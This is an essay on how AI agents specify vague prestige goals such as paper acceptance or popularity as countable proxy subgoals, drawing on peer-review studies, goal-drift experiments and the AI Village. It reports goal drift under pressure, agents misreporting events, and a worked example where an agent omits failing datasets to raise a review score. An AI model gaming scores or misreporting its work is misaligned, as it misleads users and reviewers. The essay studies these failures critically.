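# How Agents Turn Vague Prestige Goals into Concrete Proxy Subgoals

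## What makes a goal a prestige goal

A prestige goal is one that is reached only when other people or an institution judge someone or their work favourably. Examples include winning a prize, getting a paper into a scientific conference, and becoming popular with an audience. Philosophers and economists have long studied how people pursue such goals, usually under the headings of honour, glory or esteem. People have now begun to give them to AI agents.

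An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps towards a goal. Most current agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop to act in. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an open research question and six days to produce a paper worthy of publication at a top AI conference. The agent was the model Claude Opus 4.8 running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had a Linux machine, web access, credits for renting processors and $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and it could hand work to subagents and keep a research log. It could run hundreds of experiments, but none of them could establish whether the paper was worthy of publication. An agent in that position has to work towards a proxy subgoal, something more concrete that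 it can check, and which one it picks will depend a good deal on who judges the result.

### Merit, signal and recognition

Suppose a researcher submits a paper to a machine-learning conference on a new training method that needs half the usual amount of data. Recognition is a favourable judgement, in this case the decision to accept the paper, and the body or public that gives it is the recognising institution. Merit is the quality that recognition should reflect, which here means whether the method works, whether it is new and whether anyone will have a use for it. The reviewers cannot observe merit directly, so they rely on signals, which are anything that judges can observe and take as evidence of merit. Here the signals are about nine pages of text, a table of results, code if the author supplies it, and later the author's answers to the reviewers' questions.

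Each of these can occur without the others. The method may work, but the paper may be too muddled for reviewers to see the point. Or a mistake in the results table may make a useless method look strong, and reviewers may well not catch it. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

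### Testing the definition

The word "only" matters in the definition because other people's judgement is part of what it means to achieve a prestige goal. If a committee wrongly rejects the paper on the training method, the author has still failed to get it accepted. Mathematicians also submit their proofs to other people's judgement, but a referee's approval is just evidence that a proof is valid, so the theorem is still proved if the referee wrongly rejects it.

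Five wordings show how much can change with a few words.

| Goal | Who decides success | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prove this theorem" | Nobody; the proof is valid or it is not | Once the proof exists | The proof, which a computer can check if the author writes it in a formal language |
| "Write a paper worthy of acceptance" | Nobody in particular; in practice, whoever grades it | When somebody grades it | The paper, held against the standards of the field |
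| "Get a paper accepted" | The conference's reviewers and chairs | On the day the conference notifies authors | The paper, the reviews, the author's replies and the reviewers' discussion |
| "Reach 1,000 citations" | Later authors, each separately | Over years, with no fixed date | A count in a citation index |
| "Become a leading researcher" | Unspecified: colleagues, employers, prize committees, journalists | Never finally | Whatever those people happen to look at |

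The theorem is plainly not a prestige goal and acceptance plainly is one. The other three take more thought.

Strictly speaking, writing a paper worthy of acceptance is a goal about merit, because a worthy paper stays worthy even if a committee rejects it. But nobody has a way to test worthiness without judges. Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from two unpublished conference submissions and asked the researchers who wrote those submissions to grade the agent's papers on a six-point scale, as conference reviewers would. The team also told the agent that it would be assessed against the NeurIPS review form. When a grader's score decides whether the agent has succeeded, and the agent knows this, its goal is very close to a prestige goal, however carefully the user worded the request.

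Reaching a thousand citations meets the definition of a prestige goal only to the extent that citing a paper is a way of judging it favourably. It looks like the most objective target in the table because anyone can look the number up, but authors also cite work to attack it or because everybody else cites it. "Become a leading researcher" is clearly a prestige goal, but it has no fixed judge, date or list of evidence, so whoever takes it on must first decide whose opinion counts.

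### Esteem, popularity, awards and rank

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit give the fullest account of what people want when they seek recognition. They use "esteem" to mean an attitude. In the simplest case, described in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (2004), one person acts, another observes and spontaneously thinks well or badly of the act, and the actor cares which. Their earlier paper, *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000), argues that two properties of esteem make it an odd thing to compete for.

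Nobody can give esteem at will. If you pay me to think well of you, I can't simply decide to do so, because my opinion depends on how you strike me. But I can choose to provide services that tend to produce esteem: attend to your work, testify in its favour, or let you associate with me so that you gain some of my standing.

The other is scarcity. People judge one another against a baseline, which in Brennan and Pettit's account is how others in the same group behave. A householder who clears litter from the pavement gets more credit on a street where nobody else bothers. As more people compete, the baseline rises and the same level of esteem takes more effort, which their book *The Economy of Esteem* (2004) describes as a price. Tanesini (2018), in *Caring for esteem*, says instead that observers typically measure a performance against their own abilities, as when we admire someone who can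 juggle five balls. If that is right, novices are easier to impress than experts, and an agent free to choose its audience has a reason to choose novices.

Popularity is how many people know and like something. It overlaps with esteem, but Brennan and Pettit point out that a name can become widely recognised without anyone thinking well of its bearer. In their account, the strength of esteem depends on the audience's quality as well as its size. Quality includes how attentive and discerning its members are and how much esteem they themselves enjoy, none of which a follower count measures.

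Formal awards differ from both because a body deliberately confers them. A prize or an acceptance is therefore closer to what Brennan and Pettit call testimony than to esteem itself, and testimony, unlike a private opinion, is open to bargaining and favouritism. Institutions guard against this with rules about who may judge. For example, NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* for 2026 lists family members, doctoral advisers and their students, and co-authors from the past three years as having a conflict of interest.

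Rank is different again because not everyone can come first, so a person can gain rank simply because rivals do worse. Conference acceptance is partly like this. NeurIPS accepted 414 of 1,678 submissions in 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021) and 5,290 of 21,575, or 24.52%, in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). Submissions grew almost thirteenfold, but the share accepted stayed at about a quarter. Whether or not the chairs think in terms of a quota, an author's chances depend on what everyone else submits.

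Brennan and Pettit describe three ways to compete for esteem. People can perform better. They can seek publicity, so that more of the right people notice their successes and fewer notice their failures. They can also work on the framing, which means influencing which qualities count and who serves as the comparison. Their example of framing is an academic with a modest research record who argues that the department should value teaching more. Only better performance adds merit. Publicity and framing can help judges see real merit, but they work just as well for someone who has none, and outsiders often find it hard to tell whether the merit is real.

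### Does aiming at admiration defeat it?

There is an old argument that recognition is the wrong thing to aim at. The social theorist Jon Elster's *States that are essentially by-products* (1981) describes a class of states that "can only come about as the by-product of actions undertaken for other ends". One of its examples is the wish to be well known as an anonymous donor. Elster's *Explaining Social Behavior* adds falling asleep, forgetting and laughing, and puts musical glory and social success in the same class. Elster's most quoted version of the argument, which Brennan and Pettit take up, is that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". On this view, a scholar who is motivated by reputation is less likely to earn one.

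The argument conflates two mechanisms. Sometimes the aim harms the performance, as when a musician plays worse because he is thinking about glory. In other cases, the aim leaves the performance intact but makes it weaker evidence of the quality being judged. Elster retells Montaigne's story of Aristodemus, whom the Spartans judged the bravest man in a battle. They refused him the prize because he had fought to wipe out an earlier disgrace. His motive did not change the risks he took, but it made them less convincing as evidence of courage.

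Brennan and Pettit reply that this second mechanism applies to virtues but hardly to abilities. If I find out that you were kind in order to impress me, I lose my evidence that you are kind. But playing a difficult piano piece to impress me still shows that you can play the piano, though I may think you vain. They give mathematics as another example. They also doubt that people much mind a moderate desire for esteem, since someone wholly indifferent to what others think would strike most of us as shameless.

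A conference paper is judged mostly on ability. Whether a training method needs only half the data does not depend on what its author hoped for, and under anonymous review the reviewers do not know who the author is. But they take a good deal on trust, above all that the author ran the experiments as described and left out nothing damaging. Elster's point applies again to this question of honesty, because an author who cares only about acceptance gives reviewers less reason to believe what they cannot check.

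People do win recognition by aiming at it. Elster's own book gives the example of Aeschylus, who wrote plays for a dramatic competition and was so upset at losing to the young Sophocles that he left Athens for Sicily. Nobody gets a conference paper accepted as a by-product of doing something else, because somebody has to submit it. AI systems have also succeeded this way, and Kirgis and colleagues list two cases from 2025. The company Sakana submitted three manuscripts by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it by prior agreement. The company Intology reported that the main ACL conference on language research had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though humans helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to reviewers. These cases show that deliberate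 pursuit can succeed, but not how often, because, as Kirgis and colleagues also observe, a developer can submit many machine-written papers and report only the acceptances.

So Elster's claim is too strong as a general rule about recognition. It is most plausible for admiration of character, and it fails for awards that people have to apply for. For esteem of a piece of work, the motive matters when the judges can see it or when it changes the work. Brennan and Pettit think the desire for esteem usually stays in the background. In their view, most researchers work from interest or habit and would notice that they need esteem only if it stopped coming. They call this "virtual" pursuit and suspect that it is the most effective kind. An AI agent told to get a paper accepted, by contrast, has the goal of recognition in its instructions from the first step and can consult them at every decision.

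### How a conference decides, and how reliably

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how NeurIPS chose papers in 2021, when they were its programme chairs. Authors submitted anonymised papers at the end of May. More than 8,000 reviewers scored them, and nearly every paper had at least three reviews by the time authors saw the reviews in August. Authors had a week to reply, and then the reviewers discussed each paper. One of 708 area chairs ran each discussion, wrote a summary and recommended a decision. Another 95 senior area chairs tried to keep standards consistent and helped the four programme chairs make final decisions. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions, or 25.6%.

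The scoring scale has changed. In 2014 it ran from 1 ("trivial or wrong or known") to 10, with the acceptance threshold between 5 and 6. Reviewers had to comment on quality, clarity, originality and significance, then give a single score that combined all four. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the programme that year, suspect that reviewers weight the four criteria differently. Scores inform the decision but don't determine it. The 2025 chairs reported that acceptances were generally consistent with reviewers' impressions, and that they checked many of the outliers by hand but didn't have time to check them all.

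NeurIPS has twice measured how far a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence split the reviewers at random into two committees and sent 170 of the submissions to both. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They duplicated a random 10% of submissions, assigned each pair twice the usual number of reviewers, split the reviewers at random between the two copies, and placed the copies under different area chairs and senior area chairs. The submitting authors knew about the duplication and answered each set of reviews separately, but the committees did not know. Among the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews went out, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0%.

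The committees' 23% disagreement rate was about a third lower than chance would produce. Two committees that each accepted papers at random with probability *p* would disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them, which is 35.1% at the experiment's average acceptance rate of 22.7%. The disagreement looks worse when only accepted papers are counted. The two committees made 206 and 195 acceptances, and in 203 of those 401 cases (50.6%) the other committee rejected the paper, so about half the accepted papers would have failed with different reviewers. The 2014 figure was also about half, though Cortes and Lawrence warn that with so few papers it could be anywhere between roughly 38% and 62%.

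Some of the disagreement is over papers that could reasonably go either way. The disagreement rate fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted the committees as agreeing wherever an area chair had marked a decision as one that could move up or down. Honours above plain acceptance depended much more on luck. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

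Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

where *f*ᵢ is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, *b*ⱼ is the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The fitted variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for harshness, then, about half the variation in scores (1.27 out of 2.55) was opinion that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

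The shared half may not be merit. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers for the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence also compared scores with citations seven years later and found no significant correlation among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among rejected papers (0.22). Citations are a rough measure of merit, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which by itself lowers the correlation. Still, the pattern fits their interpretation that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

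Nobody has published a third experiment of this kind. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated the same quantity from the public scores of 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found 20–25% disagreement, with no robust trend over time. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because Huang's method gives 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, while the 2021 experiment found 26.6% after excluding withdrawn papers.

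This noise gives anyone whose goal is acceptance a reason to resubmit rejected papers. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted unchanged by the other. Human authors do try again. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 of them in other venues. The most common venue was the AI conference AAAI, with 72 papers. Its deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions.

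## How a vague end becomes a list of subgoals

Before an agent can look for ways to achieve a goal as vague as "become a leading researcher", it has to decide what a leading researcher is. It might be someone with many papers, someone whose methods other people use, or someone journalists call for comment, and each reading requires different work. Philosophers use the term "specification" for deciding what would count as reaching an end.

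### Specifying the end and finding the means

*Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) gives the example of Aramis, a French public transport project on which government bodies and the contractor Matra Transport spent around half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. Aramis was to be a guided system that would carry each passenger straight to their destination without stops or changes. A commuter stuck in traffic might well want someone to build it tomorrow. But that description was too vague to imply any parts, so the designers had to finish deciding what they wanted before they could ask a supplier to bid on one.

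According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Practical Reason*, people often want to succeed in their careers without being clear about what success would require of them, and an end that vague gives them no basis for choosing means or ranking outcomes.

Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), finds in Aristotle a distinction between means that cause an end and things that are themselves part of reaching it. A cloak is a means to keeping warm because it causes a result that we can describe without mentioning cloaks. For a researcher, a faster computer is a means to making a discovery, but making discoveries is part of being a good researcher. Whether a conference acceptance is part of the end depends on how the end is specified. For someone who aims to be a good researcher, an acceptance is at most a help or a piece of evidence, but for someone who aims to be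 a recognised one, it is part of the end, even when the paper is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can use reason to specify an end or whether the choice is just a matter of taste. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, a chapter of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, treats specification as a form of reasoning distinct from applying a rule or working out means. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, responds to the worry that the choice is arbitrary by arguing that a person has many ends, and a good specification of one fits the rest. Someone who wants recognition but also wants to be honest has a reason to reject some versions of success that the wish for recognition alone would allow. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai took a stronger view in 1962, which *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* summarises as the claim that all genuinely practical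 reasoning is about ends. A tradition going back to David Hume holds instead that reason can only find means to ends that we already have.

The dispute matters less for an AI agent working for a user, because the agent's specification is wrong, in a plain sense, if the user would reject it. But Richardson's remedy is harder for the agent to apply, because a person specifying their own career goal can consult everything else they care about, while the agent has only a sentence or two of instructions and whatever it can infer about the user's other ends.

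The classic account of the other operation, finding means, comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In the late 1950s, they and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal state, picked a difference between them, and looked for an action that reduces differences of that type. If it could not yet take the action, it made the missing condition a subgoal and repeated the process. Suppose the goal is to submit a paper. The draft has no results, so the agent needs to run experiments. Experiments need processors, so renting processors becomes a subgoal. This continues until the agent reaches a subgoal it can act on now.

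This procedure needs a description of the goal precise enough to compare with the present. "Submitted" is already precise enough, but somebody has to specify what "recognised" means first.

Mistakes in choosing means are also easier to notice than mistakes in specifying the goal. If the agent picks the wrong means, some difference between its situation and the goal remains, for example because the experiment crashes or the processors never arrive. A bad specification produces no such failure, because the agent measures every later difference against it. An agent that has taken "recognised" to mean "has 5,000 followers" will see steady progress as it gains followers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that specification has no clear criteria of success and that people often can't tell when they have finished it. With a prestige goal, the judges' verdict eventually provides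 an outside check, but it comes months later, and a single acceptance or rejection is too noisy to be much evidence of whether the agent understood the goal.

### Subgoals that stand in for the goal

James March and Herbert Simon described the same difficulty in human institutions in *Organizations* (1958). They call a goal operational if there is some way to test actions against it. A government agency's goal of promoting the general welfare isn't operational, because officials can't use it to tell which of two policies is better. The agency can connect this goal to action only through subgoals that officials can test their actions against, such as building a certain number of houses. Officials can't test whether the subgoals serve the general welfare, so they assume they do and treat the subgoals as the goals in day-to-day decisions.

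They also explain why subgoals become entrenched even when nobody is cynical. Once an organisation divides up the work, each department mostly receives information about its own subgoal. Its members mostly talk to one another and interpret what they see with that subgoal in mind.

Teams of language-model agents divide up work in much the same way, and Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) use March and Simon's picture to describe them in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. They treat a run as a series of temporary subgoals and say that goal drift occurs when one of these comes to dominate the overall goal. In one example, some agents search for an answer, and a verifier whose job is to admit only answers that are beyond doubt keeps sending back correct ones. In another, a single agent finds the name of the actress it needs in its first search, then runs three more searches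 on the same film.

Shen and colleagues trained a separate model to watch such runs and step in. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, it raised performance by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task on average. Without the training, the gain was 1.84 points. The training compared how runs ended with and without an intervention, so it required scoring many finished runs, which is easy when questions have known answers but very hard when the goal is a reputation.

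### How a language-model agent plans

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent simple enough to show each step. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, tools for reading and writing files. The model reads the user's message, if there is one, and writes down the task it will attempt, which may refine or replace the user's request. It then plans, writes code, reads the output, and repeats until it has finished, when it saves notes to a file. The scaffold clears the rest of the record, and the next run begins with a new task based on those notes.

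When the user set no task, the agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a Celsius–Fahrenheit converter, and several programs to detect perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in the text that such models train on.

Models probably treat prestige goals in a similar way. Most of the many texts about how people become known as researchers give the same advice: publish at good venues, give talks, post about your work, collect citations. A model that has to specify "recognised" is likely to start from that list. This is an inference from toy programs, and the study did not test it. If it is right, the problem is that the advice was written for humans. A person who has published ten papers has usually learned a field along the way, so the papers are also a sign of expertise. An agent may be able to do everything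 on the list without gaining that expertise.

Next the agent writes a task list. According to Shen and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, plan by splitting a goal into subgoals and verify the result before they stop. Each item on the list works best if the agent can answer yes or no to "is this done?"

To check off milestones, the model in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) rereads its screenshots and action log at every step. It assesses which milestones it has reached, whether it has completed the current one, and what should come next. If a milestone is still open, the model replans towards it. Once a milestone is closed, the model can disregard it.

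Long runs produce more text than a model can usefully hold, so the agent or its scaffold condenses the record, and information gets lost in the process. Nachkov and colleagues' agent sometimes forgot to note that it had finished a task and then set itself the same task again. Sometimes it wrote down the result but not the task. When users asked for more novel tasks, it complied in the next run but never saved the request, and soon lost it. It did best when the researchers encouraged it to record the task, the action and the outcome together. Larger models surely make fewer of these mistakes, so the study is better evidence of what can get lost than of how often that happens.

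The agent then replans from its notes. Many scaffolds keep the exact wording of the user's instruction in the model's context throughout. But the agent's interpretation of that instruction is in the plan, and when the agent replans, it usually changes its methods without revisiting the interpretation. A note such as "paper 1: score 5, target 6" can easily remain after any record of why the agent wanted the score is gone.

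### What milestones gain

There are still good reasons to give agents milestones. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied agents on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The most common failure was getting stuck midway and repeating the same few actions, with rates of roughly 42% to 49% across the models they examined. In one task, the agent had to find on a map where a production called *The Chair* was filmed in Pennsylvania. The two natural milestones were to find the right Wikipedia page to identify the college and then to search for that college on the map. In the failed run, the agent opened the page for a 2007 film with the same name at its third step and never recovered.

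The team had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write milestones for each task. Using them as a running checklist raised Gemini's success rate by about ten percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also used milestones in training. Reinforcement learning on such tasks normally gives a reward only if the agent reaches the final goal, so the model learns little from a long run that nearly works. They added a progress label as a second signal. If a task has *K* milestones, the label rises evenly from *j*/*K* when the agent completes milestone *j* to (*j* + 1)/*K* when it completes the next. In their example, a successful run completes the first two of three milestones at steps 2 and 4, so step 3 gets a label of 0.5. The check for the last milestone passes at step 6, but they stretch the final segment to the end of the run at step 9. Otherwise the label would stop rising while the agent still had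 work to do.

This training raised the open model Gemma3-12B's task success rate from 6.4% to 43.0%. Milestones can't account for all of that gain, because WebRL, the best earlier open system, had already reached 38.4% with its own reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues also measured how well the milestones stood in for the goal, which people who set subgoals rarely do. They scored each run by the fraction of milestones completed,

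*s* = (*z*₁ + … + *z*_K) / *K*

where each *z* is 1 for a completed milestone and 0 otherwise. This score separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.84. That means that if we pick one successful run and one failed run at random, the successful run has the higher score about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. A full checklist was a weaker guarantee. Of the runs that completed every milestone, 79% succeeded, so about a fifth ticked every box and still failed. And only 60% of the successful runs had completed every milestone, because agents sometimes found another route.

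The tasks used to test these milestones were short, every run ended in a verdict, and the team kept revising the prompt that generated the milestones until the milestones predicted success well. An agent trying to become a recognised researcher has no set of finished careers to tune its list against, so completing the list is likely to be weaker evidence of success than completing the milestones was here.

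### Why countable subgoals tend to survive

Of the subgoals an agent might write down, those with numbers in them seem especially likely to last. The most obvious reason is that the agent can check them without help. It can tell whether it has submitted two papers, but not whether it has improved the field's understanding of data efficiency. Wang and colleagues' results show that agents do better with checkable milestones, but they only compared agents with and without milestones, so the results don't show that agents drop subgoals they can't check. March and Simon argue that human organisations do this, but for AI agents it is still a conjecture.

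Counts also give quick feedback. A follower count can change within hours, while other researchers may take years to adopt a method. Models improve when trained on progress signals, which is good evidence that frequent feedback helps them learn. A stronger claim, plausible but untested here, is that models trained largely on tasks with quick scores go on to prefer subgoals with quick scores outside training.

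A count also has an end state. An agent can finish "reach 100 citations" but not "do better work", so an agent told to finish its list has some reason to rewrite or ignore items like the second. This is pure conjecture, and Shen and colleagues' examples give some reason to doubt that end states matter so much, because their search agent carried on after it had what it needed.

Finally, numbers survive summarising. "Score 5, target 6" cannot be shortened further, but "make the argument convincing to someone who doubts that the method generalises" loses its point when shortened. Nachkov and colleagues' agent sometimes kept its results and lost the tasks behind them, which fits this account, though they report no frequencies and did not compare countable with uncountable items. A simple, direct test would give agents lists that mix the two, have them condense their notes many times, and check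 which items are left.

A countable subgoal may still be a good one, but it may not stay good once the agent is working to raise the number. Goodhart's law describes this problem.

### A worked goal tree

The following constructed example shows a plan an agent might write in response to "become a recognised machine-learning researcher". The plan uses the imaginary training method from the previous section, which is supposed to need only half the usual data.

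*Specification: by the end of next year, two papers at leading conferences, 100 citations and 5,000 followers.*

1. Two accepted papers
   - 1a. Choose a topic that many recent papers address.
   - 1b. Find out whether the new method really needs half the data, by testing it on five datasets.
   - 1c. Write a paper that scores at least 6 out of 10 from an automated reviewer, a language model that scores papers as a conference reviewer would.
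   - 1d. Submit the paper, and send it to the next conference if this one rejects it.
2. 100 citations
   - 2a. Get three other research groups to use the method on their own data.
   - 2b. Write to fifty authors of related papers and suggest that they cite this one.
3. 5,000 followers
   - 3a. Post every day about new results in the field.

One way to find where the method's merit stops mattering is to suppose that the method doesn't work and ask which items the agent could still complete. Branch 3 is unaffected because it never depended on the method. In branch 2, the agent could write the fifty emails just as easily, but it would have trouble with 2a, because three groups trying the method on their own data would soon notice that it saves them nothing.

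In branch 1, subgoal 1b is to find out whether something is true, so the agent can complete it even if the answer is no. Suppose it finds that the method works on three datasets and fails on two. It writes this up, and the automated reviewer gives the paper a 5 and complains about the two failures. The agent then replans. It could investigate why the method fails there, which might lead to a better method. It could explain the failures more clearly. Or it could leave the two datasets out, which takes a few minutes. Any of these might raise the score to 6. This is the branch where merit stops being part of the goal, because 1c requires only a score and doesn't distinguish between these options.

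The underlying mistake is in the specification. An agent can reach all three of its numbers without anybody learning anything true or getting any use out of the method. An alternative specification is "by the end of next year, three outside groups have cut their data needs with this method, and people in the field know whose method it is." Item 2a is then part of the end itself, in Wiggins's sense, and papers are one means to it. A high score for a misleading table doesn't bring the agent any closer to that end. But the agent can't check alone whether it has met this specification, the feedback is slow, and it could fail because three busy groups never got round to trying the method. If the reasons given above are right, an agent left to itself will tend towards the first specification.

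### Bad specification and goal drift

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal during a long run. An agent that leaves out the two datasets because the plan above calls for a 6 has not drifted, since it is still following its original plan. A gap between the instruction and the agent's first plan points to bad specification, while a gap between its first and last plans may be drift. The experiments on drift deliberately start from clear goals to isolate it from bad specification.

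*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, set a goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Each simulated quarter, the agent traded stocks, some of which suited the assigned goal while the rest suited a rival goal, in this case profit. It also received news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which directly told it to change its goal.

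The main drift score compares the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when it is under no pressure (*φ*_b) with the share it invests that way under test (*φ*_e).

drift through action = max(0, *φ*_b − *φ*_e)

An agent that goes from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. The team ran each condition with 20 random seeds on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

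When the prompt stated the goal plainly, all four models drifted over 30 quarters. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make profits. A firmer prompt that called this the model's "one and only goal" removed nearly all of the drift. The pressure worked better when it appealed to the model's helpfulness, for example by mentioning the needs of pension funds.

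Another version of the experiment more closely resembles a subgoal replacing the original goal. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit as a step towards cutting emissions, and to switch once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the agents had pursued profit, the worse they did at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, and in 240 runs it never scored above zero for drift through action, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. The models more often failed by omission, buying the right new stocks but not selling the old ones.

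To test whether the models drifted because their instructions were too far back in the text, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a filler message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone probably doesn't explain it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this second result were not statistically significant, and the team calls it only suggestive.

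If agents imitate what is already in the record, it should matter whose record it is. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with newer models in the same simulated fund, using 10 seeds per experiment. They changed the score so that an agent could recover from an earlier lapse:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

This score is 0 when the whole budget is invested in line with the goal, 0.5 when it is split evenly, and 1 when drift is complete. Under the original pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero for all 30 quarters.

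The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When the inherited record included 32 quarters of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift. The others mostly invested new money correctly but left the old holdings unchanged.

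This matters for agents that hand work to subagents or pick up a project from notes, as research agents often do. A capable model may keep to its goal when it starts fresh but still continue a mistake it inherits. The effect varies with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, models were assigned to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but were under pressure to treat the sickest first, and most recovered well after taking over. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio.

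They also tested whether models resist drift just because they obey the system prompt. They put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message directly after it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, but it was also among the models most prone to inheriting drift, so obedience alone can't explain the results.

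Some of the apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. Under the original firm prompt, GPT-5-mini often described its goal correctly but didn't fully act on it after a takeover. It followed the goal consistently once Menon and colleagues specified that the budget it had to use included the stocks already in the portfolio. Before that, it may have interpreted "budget" as only new money.

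## What agents do when asked to win an audience

The AI Village gives agents vague goals in the real world, whereas the drift experiments gave them clear goals inside a simulation. The village's agents mostly work on their own for days or weeks at a time. Several of their goals have been to win an audience, so there is a long public record of the subgoals agents choose when strangers decide whether they succeed.

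### The AI Village

AI Digest, a non-profit project that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the village on weekdays since April 2025. The village began with four agents working two hours a day. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, counts 27 agents working eight hours a day. They are leading models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

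In the AI Village, as Binksmith describes it in *How the AI Village works*, each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, an email account and access to a shared group chat. At every step the agent receives a prompt with basic instructions, a reminder of the current goal, its own notes and the latest events. It picks one action, such as a click or a chat message, and the scaffold carries it out and prompts the agent again. Every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to write down whatever it wants to remember before starting a fresh session. When the notes get too long, the agent has to condense them.

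The organisers usually announce a new goal on a Monday and send one to four more messages during the week, so the agents choose most of their subgoals themselves. But the organisers sometimes include subgoals in the opening message. The scaffold also rules out some options and nudges agents that stop working. Outsiders write to the agents with suggestions, which some agents readily adopt.

In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the village's events "existence proofs". They show that agents can do something unprompted, but not how often they would. Each model has a single copy in the village, and its notes carry over from one goal to the next, so a habit may come from the model or from that copy's history. Agents also imitate one another in the chat, so three agents doing the same thing is weaker evidence than three separate trials.

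The record is patchy. AI Digest publishes a summary of each goal, written by a language model. Its *AI Village dataset* comes with a warning that the model could not see what the agents did in their computer sessions, and that agents sometimes misreport what happened. A human observer's account of the same run, where one exists, deserves more weight.

| Goal | What the organisers asked for | What the agents chose | Audience |
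|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle game, November 2025 | A popular daily game like Wordle | A game modelled on Connections; 120–150 promotional emails | About 25 visitors |
| Substack, November 2025 | A blog each, readers, and posts that respond to other bloggers | A niche for each blog; comments on other sites; repairs to an unrelated project | 98 subscribers for the leading blog |
| YouTube, May 2026 | One to ten good videos per channel, without promotion | Ten videos on the first day for several agents; later, reviews of one another's videos | 76 views for one well-received video |

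### A puzzle game

On 3 November 2025 the organisers gave the agents two weeks to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. The agents could build and test a game themselves, but its popularity depended on strangers.

According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, the agents considered games about historical dates, colours and geography before settling on a version of Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups. They didn't get it online until the fourth day. They blamed the hosting services and browsers for most of their trouble, though the mistakes were nearly always their own. They then spent much of their time waiting.

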